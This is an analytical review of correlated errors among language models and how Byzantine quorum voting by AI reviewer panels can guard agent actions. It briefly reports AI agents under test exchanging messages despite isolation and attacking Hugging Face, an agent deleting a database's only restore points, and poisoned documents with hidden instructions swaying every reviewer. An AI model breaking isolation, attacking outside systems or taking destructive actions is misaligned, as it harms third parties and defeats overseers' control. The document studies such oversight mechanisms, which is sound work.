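Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes across several hundred models, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Stanford runs one, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, runs the other. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

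| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Helm) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because exam writers include wrong answers meant to look right. People who didn't know the answer would probably also agree more often than chance, so the figures do not show that models resemble each other more than people do. Agreement on wrong answers still makes a group's vote less reliable, whatever causes it.

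Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed, so a designer who picks the best model from each company can't count on independent votes. Goel and colleagues (2025), using a measure that corrects for accuracy, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Models from different companies can make the same errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

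They also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers counted as correct when the grader had made the same mistake. Receiver-side scoring has the same weakness.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even larger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

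### A correlation of 0.77 in forecasting

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all several generations behind the current ones. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was that estimate minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. Leaving out the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference (0.78).

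Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The correlation alone cannot support that conclusion, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlated even if the forecasts are independent. Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters make independent guesses scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86, which is higher than the figure for the models. The human correlations that Spiro uses for comparison, typically between 0.1 and 0.3, come from other research and may not involve comparable questions.

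All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The website's human forecasters did much better on the same questions, with a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. But the models had only a title and a background description, and the human forecasters could update their predictions while a question was open.

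### What voting adds

Shared errors would matter less if voting still improved accuracy. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using questions with two possible answers. They asked five open models from three families each question 25 times, then combined the answers within each model and across all five.

No way of combining answers consistently did better than a single answer. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence didn't help, because confidence tracked agreement with other models about as well as it tracked being right. Another method, meant for cases where a few experts know the truth and expect to be outvoted, selects the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the answer it selected was right 80% of the time. The models got only 5.7%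 of those questions right, when guessing would have given 50%, so by Condorcet's theorem a majority vote should be even less accurate than a single model.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked models the same mathematics problems 200 times each. The most common answer, which a vote among the model's own answers would select, was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems from MATH, a standard set, and on 4% to 76% of the harder AIME competition problems, depending on the model. On the MATH problems where the vote failed, 65% to 87% of the wrong responses were the same wrong answer. On AIME, 20% to 63% were.

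Models must share habits as well as beliefs, because some pairs agree more often than chance even when there is nothing to know. When models were shown random strings of characters and had to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs had agreement scores of up to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A shared preference for one letter could explain this, though, and may have little effect on questions where the models have evidence to go on.

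Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how far a larger group can reduce error. In their model, an agent has a hidden score for each question and gets the question wrong if the score is too low:

Z = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ.

U is common to all agents and represents how easy the question is for them as a group, while ξ is independent for each agent. In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is generally higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. If every agent is right with probability α, the error of even an infinitely large group cannot fall below

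Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit applies even with the best possible way of combining the answers.

Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55 for twelve models on medical exam questions. At that value, agents that are each right 80% of the time can never get their joint error below about 13%. In the experiments, the best combination of five models was wrong on 16.3% of the questions, only about 0.6 percentage points less than the strongest single model, which was wrong on about 16.9%.

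### Shared dispositions and influence

Agents can fail together because they share a disposition, which would lead them to make the same mistake even if they never communicated. They can also fail together when one agent makes a mistake and others adopt it after reading its messages.

The software reviewers' wrappers can reduce the reviewers' influence on one another by collecting and signing every vote before any reviewer sees the others' votes. That does not help if the reviewers would all have voted the same way on their own.

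In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. A group of 1,200 can tolerate at most 399 Byzantine members, so no general Byzantine protocol could have guaranteed anything with about 700 faulty ones. The agents were not running such a protocol, and attacking an outside company is more serious than an honest misjudgment. Still, the case shows that a designer who assumes agents misbehave separately could badly underestimate the number of faulty agents.

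The number of participants doesn't show how many agents would have joined the attack without contact with the others. The agents were supposed to be isolated but exchanged messages, so they may have influenced each other. To separate that influence from each agent's own tendency to join, an experimenter has to run the same agents with and without access to each other's messages.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a small comparison of this kind. The groups worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. In its best-known form, the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4.

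When the experimenters hid the other agents' messages, consensus among models in chat mode collapsed, so it had depended on the agents influencing one another. Among models in reasoning mode, which work through a problem before they answer, consensus barely fell. They had probably recognized a famous puzzle and recalled its solution. On a different puzzle with the same logic, the reasoning models again agreed almost completely, but mostly on the wrong cards. The experimenters hid messages only on the famous puzzle, so the results do not show whether the wrong consensus would also have formed without communication.

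### Using different models

The obvious remedy is to use different models. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as security expert and performance expert, is easier but probably achieves less. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) compared the written reasoning of three copies with different role prompts on 100 arithmetic problems. The average similarity was 0.888, where 1 means that the vectors representing the meaning of two texts point in the same direction. Similar explanations suggest that the copies may make the same errors, but do not prove it.

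Changing the model itself reduces correlation more. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found hidden-score correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family, and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. If each agent is right 80% of the time, lowering the correlation ρ from 0.75 to 0.45 reduces the minimum error of a very large group from 16.6% to 10.5%.

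Accuracy still matters more than variety for its own sake. Turkmen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing models. A method that chose models for their different answers quickly picked weak ones, and its error never fell much below 17.3%. Their own method measured how much information each new model added about the right answer, given the models already chosen. Its first five choices came from four companies and reached an error of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

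*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a larger benefit. A panel of models from different families chose among another model's candidate answers, and on all seven benchmarks it did better than the original model did when judging its own candidates. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the original model, the panel also beat a majority vote of that model's repeated answers, by 20 points on the 2024 AIME problems but by less than 3 points on two sets of knowledge questions. A panel can beat both of these baselines and still do worse than its best member, as happened with the 15 models on Colombian law.

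Combining models also works well for some numerical estimates. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) found that combining estimates from one model or several reduced the average percentage error by up to 37 percentage points. Estimates that are too high can cancel ones that are too low, but not if all the models err in the same direction. If the true value is 100 and three models say 120, 150 and 180, their answers differ widely and their average is still 50% too high. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore defines diversity as weakly correlated errors, not as a wide spread of estimates.

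### Letting agents abstain

Karge addresses the danger of shared mistakes by letting unreliable agents withhold their votes. Each agent first answers a series of practice questions and learns after each one whether it was right. It estimates its reliability from this record, using the same beta model that Jøsang and Ismail use for reputation scores. It votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that its reliability exceeds one half.

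For example, an agent with three right answers and two wrong ones should be about 66% confident that it is right more than half the time. It votes if the designer requires 50% confidence and abstains if the designer requires 75%.

Suppose 25 agents are right 35% of the time and 25 are right 75% of the time. If all 50 vote, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If practice leads every weak agent to abstain and every strong one to vote, the figure rises to 99.7%. In Karge's simulations, which used the same mix of reliabilities, groups that allowed abstention also usually did better, but performance fell when the required confidence was so high that even good agents stopped voting.

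Karge proves a minimum success rate for such groups. Let pᵢ be the reliability of agent i, vᵢ the probability that it votes, and T the number of rounds including the final one. The majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−M² / (2 Σᵢ[(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4])), where M = Σᵢ(2pᵢ − 1)vᵢ

and M is positive. With T = 20 and perfect sorting, the guarantee is only 19% for the group of 50, far below its real success rate, but it reaches 98.7% for a group of 1,000 with the same mix.

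The proof assumes that agents err independently, so it does not cover the shared mistakes that cause the problem. Karge leaves correlated sources of information to future work and does not test the method on language models. The method also filters agents by their overall record, not by how sure they are about each question. If a shared flaw misleads every reliable agent on 10% of questions, they will all still vote on those questions, and the group will be wrong at least 10% of the time.

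An agent could instead abstain from questions it is unsure about, but this helps only if it is more likely to be wrong when it is unsure. The evidence on this is mixed. Brenne and Meske asked models for a range around each estimate and found that wider ranges correlated with larger errors, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.57. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. If agents that share a misconception are confident in it, abstention may even remove the unsure agents that would have voted correctly.

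Abstention also uses up the group's allowance for silent members, which is only one in a group of four.

A group can also decline to decide when its members disagree. Some safety systems did this with just two programs. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, that turned red whenever the two programs disagreed. In the Colombian law test, at least one model had the right answer in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. Sending every disputed question to a person would have caught those errors, but the person would also have had to review many questions that the majority got right. It might have missed the 1.6% of questions that all 15 models got wrong, since the models may all have given the same answer.

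## Whether the fault bound can be rewritten for shared errors

The classical theorem still holds when agents share errors, but f becomes hard to choose. A designer could keep the quorum argument and replace f with a fuller description of how agents fail together. Researchers did this for ordinary machines long before language models, and researchers have recently tried to extend the idea to agents that follow the protocol but make wrong judgments.

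### Listing the groups that may fail together

Malkhi and Reiter published the older version, called Byzantine quorum systems, in 1998. As Jonathan presents it, the designer first lists the fail-prone sets, which are groups of participants that might all fail in the same run. The designer then chooses quorums, which may differ in size, so that two conditions hold:

- To protect agreement, the members that any two quorums have in common must never all belong to the same fail-prone set.
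- To protect liveness, there must be a quorum with no members in the fail-prone set, whichever set fails.

These conditions explain the rule mentioned earlier, that no three fail-prone sets may cover the whole group. Suppose three sets, F₁, F₂ and F₃, do cover it. Liveness requires one quorum that avoids F₁ and another that avoids F₂. Any member of both quorums is outside F₁ and F₂, so it must be in F₃, which violates the agreement condition. If no three sets cover the group, all the members outside each fail-prone set can form a quorum, and both conditions hold.

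Suppose seven software reviewers run on models from four providers. Three reviewers use provider A, two use B, one uses C and one uses D. The designer assumes that all the reviewers using one provider may fail together, but that only one provider fails at a time. No three providers cover all seven reviewers, so suitable quorums exist. Each quorum consists of all the reviewers from three providers, so it can have as few as four votes (B, C and D) or as many as six (A, B and either C or D). The counting rule n > 3f would require ten reviewers, because it allows for any three failing together.

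If the reviewers came from only three providers, the three fail-prone sets would cover the group and no choice of quorums would work, whether there were seven reviewers or 700.

This method can handle wrong judgments as well as attacks. If the list includes every group of reviewers that might endorse the same false claim, every quorum has at least one reviewer outside each group. A false claim then cannot pass, because it would need the vote of at least one reviewer who judges it correctly.

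It is hard to list the fail-prone sets correctly. If providers A and B trained their models on the same flawed data, A and B together form one fail-prone set. The sets {A, B}, {C} and {D} then cover the whole group, and the guarantee no longer holds. A list based on provider names would have missed the link between the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues found giving almost identical wrong answers.

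Companies that run reviewers jointly may also disagree about the list. Jonathan describes a later version in which each participant draws up its own list. The condition then applies to every pair of participants: a set from one list, a set from the other, and a group that both lists allow to fail together must not together include every participant. Only participants whose lists turn out to be right get the full guarantee.

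A list of fail-prone sets also leaves out how likely each set is to fail. All seven reviewers might share a misconception that affects one change in a thousand. If the designer lists all seven as a fail-prone set, no quorums exist, and if the designer omits it, the guarantee does not cover those changes.

### Separate limits for false approvals and lost votes

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, July 2026) replaces the list with two statistical limits. The first, e, limits how many compliant agents endorse the same false claim, such as "this change is safe" when it isn't. The second, u, limits how many compliant agents fail to give usable support to a true claim because they wrongly reject it, abstain, run out of time, or give an answer that the wrappers can't match with the others. Neither number includes the f Byzantine agents.

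The designer chooses a small probability δ and sets e so that the number of compliant agents endorsing a false claim exceeds e with probability at most δ. The designer sets the limit u in the same way, using a separate probability ε.

The quorum q then has to meet three conditions. A false claim can collect at most e votes from compliant agents and f from Byzantine ones, so it cannot pass if

q > f + e.

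Two conflicting decisions cannot both pass if any two quorums share more than f members, as in the classical case:

2q − n > f.

The limit e does not appear here, because a compliant agent votes only once even when it is wrong. Finally, a true claim must be able to pass when all f Byzantine agents stay silent and u compliant agents give no usable support:

q ≤ n − f − u.

With ten agents, f = 1, e = 3 and u = 2, a false claim gets at most four votes, so q must be at least 5. Agreement requires 2q − 10 > 1, which raises the minimum to 6. A true claim gets at least seven votes, so q can be 6 or 7. If e rises to 7, a false claim can get eight votes, so q must be at least 9. But a true claim is still guaranteed only seven votes, so no value of q works.

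| e (with n = 10, f = 1, u = 2) | Most votes for a false claim | Smallest q allowed | Largest q allowed | Possible q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | None |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | None |

With whole numbers, a suitable q exists exactly when

n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u.

If e and u are both zero, this reduces to n > 3f.

The condition involving e can also be written as n − e > 2f + u. Adding an agent that shares the error never helps, because it raises both n and e by one. In the group of ten with e = 7, only three agents are outside the error, and the condition requires five. Two more agents would be enough if they did not share the error and gave usable support to true claims, since a group of twelve could use q = 9.

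Treating every mistaken agent as Byzantine is simpler, but it requires n to be at least 3(f + e) + 1, which is 13 agents for f = 1 and e = 3. With separate limits and u = 2, eight are enough. The lower number depends on the assumption that mistaken agents do not equivocate, which wrappers can enforce as long as they keep control of the signing keys.

Stricter reviewers may not solve the problem. An agent that rejects everything never endorses a false claim, but it counts toward u for every true one. Suppose stricter instructions lower e from 7 to 3 in the group of ten but raise u from 2 to 4. Then q must be at least 6 for agreement and at most 5 for liveness, so there is still no quorum size that meets both conditions.

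The quorum can be relied on to stop a false claim only if no more than e compliant agents vote for it. If δ is 5%, up to one false claim in twenty may get more votes than that, and the quorum may not stop it. Agreement does not depend on δ or ε, so if a false claim did get through, the agents would still all accept the same one.

### What votes alone cannot establish

He and Yu also prove that a limit like e, or an outside check, is necessary. Their first proof generalizes the earlier access-request example. Even with no Byzantine agents and no late messages, q compliant agents can all endorse a false claim, so agreement does not imply correctness.

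The second proof shows that no voting rule that depends only on who voted and how can prevent this, including weighted voting and unanimity. Any useful rule accepts some set of votes. The same agents could sign those votes in two situations, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. Since the votes are identical, the rule accepts the claim both times. The argument has the same form as the proof about the three generals.

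This proof allows compliant agents to make any errors. If at most e of them can endorse the same false claim, and q is greater than f + e, no false claim can get enough votes.

A third proof concerns copies of one model. Suppose six of ten reviewers are copies, q is 6, and a shared flaw makes all six endorse a particular false claim with probability 2%. The group then approves the claim with probability at least 2%, and adding copies does not lower this probability. If q were 7, the copies could not approve the claim alone, but one Byzantine agent could supply the missing vote. To guard against the shared flaw and one Byzantine agent together, q must be at least 8, which is the condition q > f + e with f = 1 and e = 6.

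He and Yu conclude that a group needs some source of information about correctness beyond the votes. Any of the following would be enough:

- a deterministic check that gives the right answer for every claim, such as a program that tests whether an access rule crosses a security boundary
- a trusted verifier, which could be a separate system or a person
- evidence that establishes the claim independently of the votes, such as a mathematical proof attached to the change
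- a justified limit on how many compliant agents endorse the same false claim

A check, a verifier or a proof can settle whether a particular claim is true. The limit e can only make false approvals rare.

These remedies also depend on each other. Estimating e requires knowing which claims in a test set are false, and that knowledge has to come from a check, a verifier or independent evidence. The limit is therefore most useful where a reliable check exists but is too slow or expensive to run on every decision.

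### Why e is hard to estimate

To set e, a tester collects false claims, asks every agent to judge each one, and counts how many endorse it. The tester then makes e high enough that the count rarely exceeds it.

As with joint failures of separately written programs, a lower rate takes more tests to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that the count exceeds e on fewer than 1% of false claims takes about 300 false claims, none of which produces a count above e. For 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.

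The correlation between pairs of agents is easier to measure, but it does not determine e. Likewise, in the earlier example, the same correlation could have come from hard questions or from a shared cause.

The estimate also goes out of date, so He and Yu suggest repeating the measurement on fresh cases after a set limit, typically 30 days. At the 0.1% level, this could mean labeling 3,000 new false claims a month. They would also discard the estimate as soon as a model, tool or document collection changes. Because providers may update a model without telling anyone, He and Yu recommend repeatedly running a fixed set of test cases to detect changes in its behavior.

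When an estimate expires, they would send decisions to people or raise the quorum to n − f, which would be nine votes in the group of ten. A true claim could then reach the quorum only if every compliant agent supported it or a Byzantine agent happened to vote for it.

An attacker can undermine even a fresh and accurate estimate. Suppose e = 3 holds for 99% of false claims, but all nine compliant agents endorse the remaining 1%. These claims would be rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who discovers what they have in common can submit only claims of that kind, and the average is then of little use. He and Yu acknowledge that the limit would then have to hold for every case the attacker could choose. Random sampling cannot establish that, because the worst cases may never appear in the sample.

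The attacker might also plant a false document where all the agents will read it. A proposal by He and Yu is to test for this with shared poisoned evidence and hidden instructions, and to count agents an attacker can influence as Byzantine. But if one document can influence all ten agents, f would have to be ten, and no protocol would work.

These problems are less serious for an organization that controls its agents' inputs and makes many similar decisions, such as routine changes to access rules, because a tester can generate realistic false claims in bulk and label them with a program. They are most serious for unusual decisions, where few comparable cases exist and a mistake may do the most harm.

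### Counting root causes

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a measure that an organization can use if it knows what its agents read, even if it cannot estimate how often they fail together. The organization lists root causes, such as a stale data feed, a corrupted document or a broken tool, and traces which reviewers each cause can reach. The score is the smallest number of root causes that together reach enough reviewers to approve a decision.

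If a decision needs three votes out of five and all five reviewers read the same stale feed, the score is 1, because one fault affects enough reviewers to decide the vote. If three reviewers have separate sources and all three must approve, the score is 3. The list of faults also includes a private fault for each reviewer, so the score cannot exceed the number of votes required.

| Reviewers | Votes required | Sources | Score |
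|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | All five read one feed | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | Two share a feed, and three have separate sources | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Three separate sources | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Three separate sources | 3 |

The measure, which requires no probabilities, is closely related to fail-prone sets. The reviewers that one root cause can affect form a group that might fail together, and the measure is the number of such groups needed to cover a quorum.

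Adding reviewers without raising the number of votes required cannot improve the score and can lower it. If two root causes reach enough reviewers to approve a decision, they still do after new reviewers join. In the example of three reviewers with separate sources, suppose two more join who read the same source as the first. If three votes are still enough, that one source now reaches three reviewers and the score drops from 3 to 1.

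Adding reviewers in this way can also break agreement, because the quorum may have to grow with the group, as it did when a fifth reviewer joined the first four.

Requiring more votes can improve the score, but not if all five reviewers read the same feed. Even a unanimous vote then has a score of 1, so the organization has to give some reviewers different sources.

He and Yu prove that an unsafe approval requires at least as many active root causes as the score. With a score of 3, two active causes are not enough. The proof assumes that every wrong approval comes from some cause on the list and that nobody has missed a connection between a cause and a reviewer. A group with a low score will not necessarily fail, because a reviewer may notice that a feed is stale and reject the change anyway.

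That assumption is hard to meet. Suppose two reviewers use different data services and both must approve, which gives a score of 2. If both services turn out to query the same database, adding it to the list lowers the score to 1. He and Yu prove that discovering more shared causes can never raise the score. An incomplete list can therefore make a group look safer than it is, and they recommend treating any unknown connection as shared.

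Models themselves may be the hardest causes of shared errors to trace. In simulations by He and Yu, groups of three reviewers needed two votes to approve a change, and one data source failed. When all three reviewers used the failed source, the groups approved 97.3% of unsafe changes with three copies of one model and 96.8% with three different models. When the reviewers used separate sources, the groups approved 6.7% in both cases.

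The simulation mainly confirms that the program follows the formula. The results do not show that using different models is pointless, because the simulation used reviewers that failed with preset probabilities instead of language models, and this comparison left out flaws shared by copies of one model. If the list included such a flaw, three copies with separate sources would have a score of 1.

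Real agents may behave differently. He and Yu prepared 120 tasks to test this but did not run them on any models. One task is a request to delete a copy of a database. A faulty monitoring service reports that nobody is using the copy, while network records and the database's own status report show active connections. When two of three votes are required, reviewers who read the accurate sources could stop the deletion if they interpret the evidence correctly.

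### A test on infrastructure changes

The closest thing to a practical test is an earlier system described in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), in which a panel of models reviews changes to cloud infrastructure before a separate program carries them out. In one example, an agent that needs disk space decides to delete a folder named "active", which it thinks holds unfinished backups. The folder actually contains the database's only usable restore points. The agent has permission to delete it, so ordinary access controls would not prevent the deletion.

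The system handles a proposed change in four steps:

1. It scores how much damage the change could do, based on factors such as whether anyone can undo it and how sensitive the data are. Weak or outdated evidence raises the score.
2. It selects two, four or seven reviewers, with more for riskier changes. It mixes model families and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and avoids reviewers whose past errors correlate too strongly.
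3. Each reviewer approves or rejects the change. The system multiplies each approval by the reviewer's weight and by a confidence figure based partly on its past accuracy. The total has to reach a threshold that rises with the risk.
4. A confident rejection from a reviewer in a critical role blocks the change, regardless of the total.

He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates, of which 310 were safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to set the weights and thresholds and kept the rest for testing. The main results cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe test scenarios, each run five times.

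| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full system without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full system with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The full system approved about two unsafe changes in 600 runs. Several copies of one model did no better than a single agent, as we would expect if the copies shared most of their errors. Review was fast and inexpensive enough for most configuration changes, with a median time of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, and a cost of about 8 cents for each of the riskiest changes.

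However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using different models. The copies all ran on a compact model, while the full system could also use two frontier models, so some of the improvement may come from better reviewers. No test used a single frontier model, or several copies of one, to review another agent's proposal.

A further analysis supports this suspicion. He and Yu resampled the reviewers' recorded outcomes to simulate different levels of correlation. The full system approved 0.1% of unsafe changes at a correlation of zero, 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. Shared errors therefore matter, but even at full correlation the full system did better than the copies of the compact model, which approved 21.0%. Independent errors cannot explain an advantage that remains when errors are fully correlated, so this remaining advantage probably comes from stronger models, specialized roles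 or vetoes.

The reviewers' roles also fit the test unusually well. One reviewer specialized in backups and another in access permissions, and the unsafe scenarios included deleting the only backup and granting excessive permissions. Replacing the specialized roles with generic ones raised unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 14.8%. A real system may face hazards that no reviewer's role covers.

The result also rests on only 120 unsafe scenarios, because five runs of the same scenario are not five independent tests. Even if the system had handled all 120 correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

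The same two researchers at OpenKedge wrote all three papers, which cover systems and measures they designed themselves. Anyone can check the threshold proofs, which rest mostly on counting votes, but the evidence about real agents is much thinner. The infrastructure test used scenarios and labels that the researchers created, and the paper does not name the models. A designer needs both e and u to choose q, but none of the papers reports a measured value of either for a real group of agents.

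## Whether agents can agree on answers that are not simply true or false

A quorum consists of votes for the same thing, so agents need a way to tell when two votes match. This is easy when the votes are "merge" or "reject", but harder when five agents each summarize a long report. Suppose at most one agent is Byzantine, so a decision takes four matching votes. If no two summaries match word for word, each has only one vote, even if all five are good. It is also unclear whether an agent counts as faulty if its summary makes nine true claims and one false one.

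The agents could avoid the matching problem by voting on one agent's text, because every vote would then refer to the same words. The main theorems in *The Honest Quorum Problem* cover this case, and He and Yu note that agents who write their own answers need a further rule for grouping those answers. But the vote covers the whole text, so if the leader offers the text with one false claim, the others must either accept that claim or reject the nine true ones.

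### Deciding when two answers match

Canonicalization converts answers into a standard form, so that answers with the same meaning become identical. A wrapper could reduce each bridge summary to three fields: the extra cost to the nearest million dollars, the main cause of the delay from a fixed list, and whether the contractor owes a penalty. Two summaries match if all three fields do. He and Yu assume that such a deterministic rule exists, an assumption left to be justified for each application. When the rule cannot handle a compliant agent's answer, that agent counts toward u, He and Yu's limit on lost support for true claims.

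The rule can make two kinds of mistakes. The first is to separate answers that mean the same thing, which loses votes. Suppose the rule misclassifies one good summary in ten, independently each time. If the Byzantine agent stays silent, the rule has to classify all four remaining summaries correctly, which happens only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The group then fails to decide about a third of the time, even though every compliant agent did its job.

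The rule may also merge answers that differ. If the standard form records that costs rose but not by how much, summaries that give $5 million, $12 million and $40 million all support the same decision. A loose rule can therefore treat several different errors as the same error.

If each wrapper applies the rule by asking a language model whether two texts match, the wrappers may count the same votes differently and reach different decisions, which would break agreement. A deterministic program avoids this problem. Running the model once and giving every wrapper the result also avoids it, but the whole group then depends on a single judgment.

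### Agreement within a distance

He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose replicating what agents believe instead of the text they produce. Each agent keeps a log of evidence, which ordinary consensus makes identical everywhere, and a separate record of the beliefs it has drawn from that evidence. The beliefs may differ in wording. A function E maps an agent's state S to its practical meaning, and two agents A and B are compatible if

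d(E(S_A), E(S_B)) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between meanings and ε is the largest distance the designer accepts. E might be a program that checks policy rules, a parser that fills in fixed fields, a trained classifier, a text embedding or a human reviewer. A designer can also define compatibility by actions, for instance by requiring only that the agents agree on which safety-critical actions are allowed.

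If agents count votes for close answers as well as identical ones, two conflicting answers can both reach a quorum. Suppose the five bridge summaries put the extra cost at $10, $11, $12, $13 and $14 million, and each summary counts as support for any figure within $3 million of its own. The figures of $10 million and $14 million then have four supporters each. Both reach the quorum, although they are too far apart to match and no agent is Byzantine. The classical overlap argument fails here because it requires each non-faulty member to vote for only one decision, and the three middle summaries support both.

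Rounding each figure to the nearest $5 million would give every summary exactly one vote. Three summaries would then support $10 million and two would support $15 million, so neither amount would reach four votes. The $12 million figure would round down to $10 million and the $13 million figure would round up to $15 million, even though they are only $1 million apart.

Comparing beliefs by distance can also miss a contradiction. In He and Yu's pseudocode, an agent compares a new belief with its existing ones, but skips the test for opposite claims if the two beliefs are within ε of each other. An embedding may place "the contractor owes a penalty" within ε of "the contractor does not owe a penalty" because the sentences share almost all their words, and the agent would then store both.

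He and Yu prove that agents' beliefs stay close on average under certain assumptions, mainly that whenever two agents absorb the same update, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by a factor γ below 1, apart from errors that add at most δ on average. The expected distance then eventually falls to at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

The guarantee for any particular moment is much weaker. With 95% confidence, the same argument bounds the distance only by 0.2/0.05 = 4. If d is cosine distance, a common measure for embeddings, that bound is useless because cosine distance never exceeds 2. He and Yu also warn that the shrinking assumption is strong and that language models do not satisfy it in general. Even where it holds, it only keeps the agents close to each other, and they could all be close to the same wrong answer.

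### Agreeing on a number

If the question has a numerical answer, agents can compromise on numbers that are close but not necessarily identical. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) requires the final numbers of all non-faulty participants to lie within a chosen distance of each other, and within the range of those participants' starting numbers. Its method trims extreme numbers in every round, as does the filtering method that Self-Anchored Consensus adapts. Each participant collects everyone's current number, including its own, and discards the f highest and f lowest. It then takes the smallest remaining number and every f-th one after it in ascending order, and adopts their average as its new number.

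Suppose four honest agents estimate the bridge's extra cost at $10, $12, $13 and $16 million. The Byzantine agent tells one of them $0 and another $100 million. The first agent discards 0 and 16 and averages 10, 12 and 13 to get 11.67. The second discards 10 and 100 and averages 12, 13 and 16 to get 13.67. These results are $2 million apart, while the original honest estimates spanned $6 million. With five agents and one fault, each round reduces the range to at most a third of its previous size, so after two rounds all honest agents are within $1 million of each other.

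The method requires at least 3f + 1 participants if messages arrive within a known time. Dolev and colleagues point out that in this case the agents could also agree exactly, by agreeing on a list of everyone's numbers and then applying the same formula to it. Approximate agreement is more valuable when messages may take arbitrarily long, because no deterministic protocol can then guarantee exact agreement. The algorithm Dolev and colleagues give for that setting needs at least 5f + 1 participants, and a later one needs only 3f + 1.

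### Choosing one of several labels

Causes of delay such as "weather", "design" and "funding" have no order, so trimming does not work for them. The usual validity condition is also very weak for such answers. As *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) describes it, the group has to decide on a non-faulty participant's value only if all non-faulty participants started with the same one. The five bridge summaries all differ, so the condition never applies to them, and a group that always returned a blank page would satisfy it.

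Berdoz and colleagues' number game used a stricter condition, strong validity, which requires that at least one non-faulty participant proposed the decided value. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of strong Byzantine consensus. In *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, Neiger (1993) showed that the number of non-faulty participants needed for strong validity depends on how many values are possible.

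With m possible values, n must be greater than mf to guarantee that the protocol decides on a value proposed by a non-faulty participant. If n is at most mf, the participants can be divided into m groups of at most f members, each starting with a different value. When everyone follows the protocol, it has to decide on one of these values. But everyone in the group that started with that value might be Byzantine and following the protocol with a false input, in which case no non-faulty participant proposed it. The messages are the same in both cases, so no protocol can avoid the problem.

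Suppose n participants, at most f of them faulty, choose among m possible values. If n exceeds both mf and 3f, and messages arrive within a known time, the participants can achieve strong validity, which means they agree on a value that a non-faulty participant proposed. They first agree on a list of everyone's values, then choose the most common one. Because the list has more than mf entries and only m possible values, the most common value appears more than f times, so at least one non-faulty participant proposed it.

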